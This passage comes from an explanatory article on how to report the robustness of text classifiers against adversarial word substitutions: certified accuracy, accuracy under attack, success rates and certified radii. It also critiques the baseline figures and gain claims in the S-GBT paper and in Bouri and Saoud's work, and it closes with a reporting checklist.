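| Outcome | Texts | Share of all texts | Share of correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any edit | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| Correct, but the attack changed the label | 140 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
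| Correct, survived the attack, no certificate | 240 | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Correct and certified | 520 | 52.0% | 57.8% |

Certified accuracy is 52% and accuracy under attack is 76%, so the true robust accuracy is between the two. The attack success rate is 140/900, or 15.6%, because only the 900 texts that the classifier originally got right can be attacked successfully.

Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are shares of all the texts, while the attack success rate is a share of the correct ones. To convert between them, the reader needs the clean accuracy:

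$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

In the example, the accuracy under attack is 0.90 × (1 − 0.156), or 76%. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives 84.4%, which is the share of correctly classified texts that survived the attack, not the accuracy under attack. Subtracting the accuracy under attack from 100% gives 24%, which overstates the attack success rate because it includes the 100 texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

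At most 380 of the 900 correctly classified texts lack a certificate, so no attack limited to three edits can succeed on more than 42.2% of the 900. The best such attack therefore has a success rate between 15.6% and 42.2%.

### What the gap means

The status of the 240 texts in the third row is unknown. They may all be robust, in which case the proof is too loose, or all fragile, in which case the attack is too weak. The size of the gap depends on both the proof and the attack, so it doesn't measure the quality of either one alone.

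The gap doesn't measure the classifier's robustness either. Jia and colleagues' normally trained network had almost no robustness, yet its gap was less than eight points. The much more robust classifier in the example has a gap of 24 points.

A better search can lower the upper limit substantially, even with the same classifier and permitted edits. Yang and colleagues ran three attacks on BERT with the same candidate words, and each could change at most 25% of the words in a text. Their own attack keeps several of the most promising edited texts at each step and looks ahead to choose the next position to edit. On 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% and their attack on 89.9%. BERT's clean accuracy is 92.27%, so its accuracy under attack on all reviews is about 26.4% with TextFooler and 9.3% with their attack.

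For short texts and small radii, a tester can close the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by trying every permitted version of each text. Yang and colleagues did this for BERT with up to five synonyms per position, on 200 randomly chosen test texts. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 words.

| Words changed | MR: robust | MR: time to certify a text | IMDB: robust | IMDB: time to certify a text |
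|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.24 seconds | 87.3% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 60.0% | 2.5 seconds | 74.1% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 43.5% | 21 seconds | 61.5% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 4 | 32.5% | 46 seconds | – | – |

These figures are exact for the texts tested, because the search found a harmful edit for every remaining text. The number of texts used to calculate them is less clear, but it cannot be exactly 200 for IMDB, because some of the IMDB percentages are not multiples of 0.5.

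When a tester runs several attacks, a text should count as surviving only if it survives all of them. Suppose a second attack on the 1,000 texts succeeds on 100, and 60 of those had survived the first. The first attack alone leaves an accuracy of 76% and the second 80%, but only 700 texts survive both, so the true robust accuracy is at most 70%. A table with one column per attack doesn't show this figure.

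### Curves, medians and means

Certified accuracy depends on the radius, so a full report draws it as a curve. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, if the classifier never abstains, and can only fall as the number of edits grows. These are the curves of two imaginary classifiers:

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 92% | 88% | 75% | 49% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
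| Classifier B | 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% | 54% | 52% | 51% | 0% |

The median certified radius, with misclassified texts counted as zero, is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. It is 2 for classifier A and 6 for classifier B. Yet B mislabels 40% of unedited texts, and A's certified accuracy at two edits is 17 points higher than B's. The median depends only on where certified accuracy crosses 50%. If A certified ten more texts in a thousand at three edits, its median would rise from 2 to 3.

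A useless classifier can have a large median certified radius. For example, if 51% of the reviews in a test set are positive, a program that labels every review positive has an infinite radius on more than half of them, so its median radius is infinite. Real classifiers show a milder form of this effect. On IMDB, CERT-ED's largest median radius came with its lowest clean accuracy, at the 99% deletion rate.

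The mean radius uses the whole curve. If $R_j$ is the certified radius of text $j$, again with zero for misclassified texts, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j=\sum_{r\ge1}\text{certified accuracy}(r).$$

The mean is 2.37 for classifier A and 3.30 for classifier B, so it also favours B, because large radii on some texts make up for errors on others. It is fairer to fix the accuracy first and then compare radii, as *AdaptDel* does when it tunes its AdaptDel+ variant.

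Some papers leave misclassified texts out of the average. Classifier A's median would then rise to 3, and a classifier that labeled one text in ten correctly could have a median of 20. A paper can also report the clean accuracy of one setting beside the radius of another, although no single classifier had both.

A curve for the whole test set can hide differences between groups of texts. *AdaptDel* sorts the test texts into four groups by length and draws a curve for each, and these curves show that the adaptive deletion rate helps mainly on the longest Yelp reviews. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the number of texts that each certificate covers, so the curves do not show how many edits a typical text withstands.

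### Abstentions and confidence

A voted classifier may return no label when the vote is too close, and an ensemble that needs a unanimous or majority decision may reject a text. Both outcomes count as failures here because neither gives the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, mislabels 40 and abstains on 60. Its clean accuracy is 90%, but dropping the abstentions from the denominator would raise it to 95.7%. A certificate that rules out wrong labels but allows rejections should not count towards certified accuracy.

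The inequality can also fail because of abstentions. An edit inside the certified radius can make the sampled vote close enough for the classifier to abstain. If the tester counts abstentions as failures, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy even though the certificate is sound. Reporting wrong labels and abstentions under attack in separate columns avoids this confusion.

A radius of zero can mean a wrong label, a margin too small to certify even one edit or, in *AdaptDel*, a disagreement between the prediction sample and the certification sample. Readers can use clean accuracy to estimate how many of the zeros come from wrong labels.

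Certified accuracy is not a strict lower limit when each certificate has a 5% error probability. Only a text that isn't robust can receive a false certificate. If 500 of the 1,000 texts in the example are not robust, up to 25 of them can be expected to receive one by chance, so the 52% could be too high by 2.5 points. At an error probability of 0.1%, the expected number falls to half a text. The choice of test texts adds a separate uncertainty, which more copies do not reduce.

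Small differences in radius need the same care. On Yelp, the mean radius of AdaptDel+ was 0.02 larger than CERT-ED's, but the standard errors were 0.016 and 0.013, so the difference is about what chance would produce.

### The figures in S-GBT

*S-GBT*, the June 2026 work on bounding second derivatives, has several of these problems. According to its abstract, the method improves "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4% over earlier methods, and the introduction gives a figure of 90.7% for Yahoo! Answers. However, the 90.7% is a convolutional network's accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, and the results table does not include certified accuracy.

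The 90.7% also covers only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. S-GBT measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 such texts, but clean accuracy on the whole test set. Accuracy under attack can therefore exceed clean accuracy, as it does in 10 of the 12 cases in S-GBT's table. Apart from sampling error, this could not happen if both counted the same texts. On Yahoo! Answers, for example, the network's clean accuracy is 63.3% and its accuracy under the PWWS attack is 88.6%. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy under attack of about 56% on all texts.

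The baselines seem to use a different denominator. The figures for standard training, interval training and three other defences are identical to those in a table published four years earlier in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022). (This Yang is not the lead author of *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.) Yang, Wang and He attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test texts and do not mention removing the misclassified ones.

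Their figures fit this reading. On five-star Yelp reviews, their interval-trained LSTM had 42.6% clean accuracy and 42.1% accuracy under PWWS. If the second figure covered only correctly labelled reviews, the attack would have succeeded on 58% of them, which is hard to believe for a network trained to withstand every synonym in the table. The remaining baseline row comes from Bouri and Saoud's 2025 work on bounding first derivatives, in which they also attacked 1,000 randomly sampled texts. None of these rows has an accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.

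With all the figures as shares of all texts, the PWWS results are:

| Dataset and network | S-GBT as printed | S-GBT, all texts | Bouri and Saoud, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 88.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 88.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 80.3% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% |

The claimed gain of 23.4 points under the particle-swarm attack is the difference between S-GBT's 90.7% and Bouri and Saoud's 67.3%. On all texts, S-GBT's figure is 57.4%, which is 9.9 points below the earlier method. S-GBT is behind that method in all 12 comparisons. By attack success rate, it is better in only one of the 12, by less than half a point.

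Bouri and Saoud may also have attacked only correctly labelled texts without mentioning it. Their 67.3% would then be 49.0% of all texts, and S-GBT would lead by 8.4 points, but it would still be behind on all three attacks for the convolutional network on IMDB. The share of test texts that survive does not rise by 23.4 points on either reading.

Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which S-GBT calls competitive. Its convolutional network scores 79.4% on IMDB, compared with 89.7% for standard training, and 63.3% on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 72.6%. Accuracy under attack does not include this loss when it is measured only on texts the model classifies correctly.

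Two of the 12 printed gains also do not match the rows above them. For the convolutional network under PWWS, the table lists a gain of 15.8 points on Yahoo! Answers, but the rows differ by 22.4, and a gain of 5.7 points on IMDB, but the rows differ by 4.0.

S-GBT's proof does not extend to the label scores, so there is no certified accuracy, and the lower limit on the network's robust accuracy on Yahoo! Answers is zero. The upper limit is at most 56.1%, but only if the attacks kept to the synonym sets that the defence is meant to cover. PWWS may have used words outside those sets, because S-GBT's setup takes eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 as the permitted synonyms but lists WordNet as the source of PWWS's replacements.

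Bouri and Saoud's paper has the same labelling problem. It reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval training, but both figures come from the particle-swarm attack on an LSTM. Interval training does produce certificates, but the table omits the share of texts they cover.

### Whose baselines

Copied baselines can mislead even when the denominator is right. Yang, Wang and He compiled their table to test their own defence, FTML, which moves synonyms' vectors closer together during training. Both later tables copy the baselines but omit FTML. Under PWWS on IMDB, FTML kept 81.1% with a convolutional network and 79.0% with an LSTM, while Bouri and Saoud's method kept 76.3% and 76.8%. FTML's 81.1% is also above S-GBT's 80.3% before any conversion.

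Results for the same defence can also differ depending on who ran it. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduced ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of synonym vectors, and reported that an LSTM kept 77.1% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS and 79.0% under genetic search. When Yang, Wang and He ran ASCC on a bidirectional LSTM, it kept 74.2% and 76.8%. Bouri and Saoud's 76.8% and 77.8% are higher than these re-run results but lower than the original ones. The networks and test texts may differ, so this doesn't settle which defence is stronger, and a lead of one to three points over a re-run baseline is weak evidence of a better defence.

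### A checklist for the table

Writers can use this list to decide what to include in such a table, and readers can use it to find what is missing.

- State which classifier each figure describes. For a voted classifier, give the number of copies at prediction and at certification, and the rule for abstaining.
- Put the edit set and the radius beside every certified figure, including whether the radius counts words, tokens or characters. State whether the attack kept to the same edits.
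- Use the same test texts in every column and give their number. Report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack as shares of all of them.
- Compare accuracy under attack with clean accuracy. If it is clearly higher, the denominators differ, and multiplying the two gives the share of all texts.
- Give the attack success rate only with the number of correctly labelled texts behind it. Count attacks that ran out of time separately.
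- Reserve the word "certified" for texts with a completed proof. If the method has only been attacked, leave the certified column empty.
- With several attacks, add a column for texts that survived all of them.
- Show certified accuracy at every radius, starting from zero edits. If there is room for only one summary, give the mean or median radius together with clean accuracy, count misclassified texts as zero, and take both from the same setting.
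- List abstentions and rejections separately from wrong labels, with and without an attack.
- Give the error probability per text and the number of false certificates to expect across the test set.
- Say who ran each baseline and on which texts. When copying rows from another paper, include that paper's own method.
- Recompute each claimed gain from the rows, and compare it with the margin of error, which is about three points either way for a figure near 50% on 1,000 texts.
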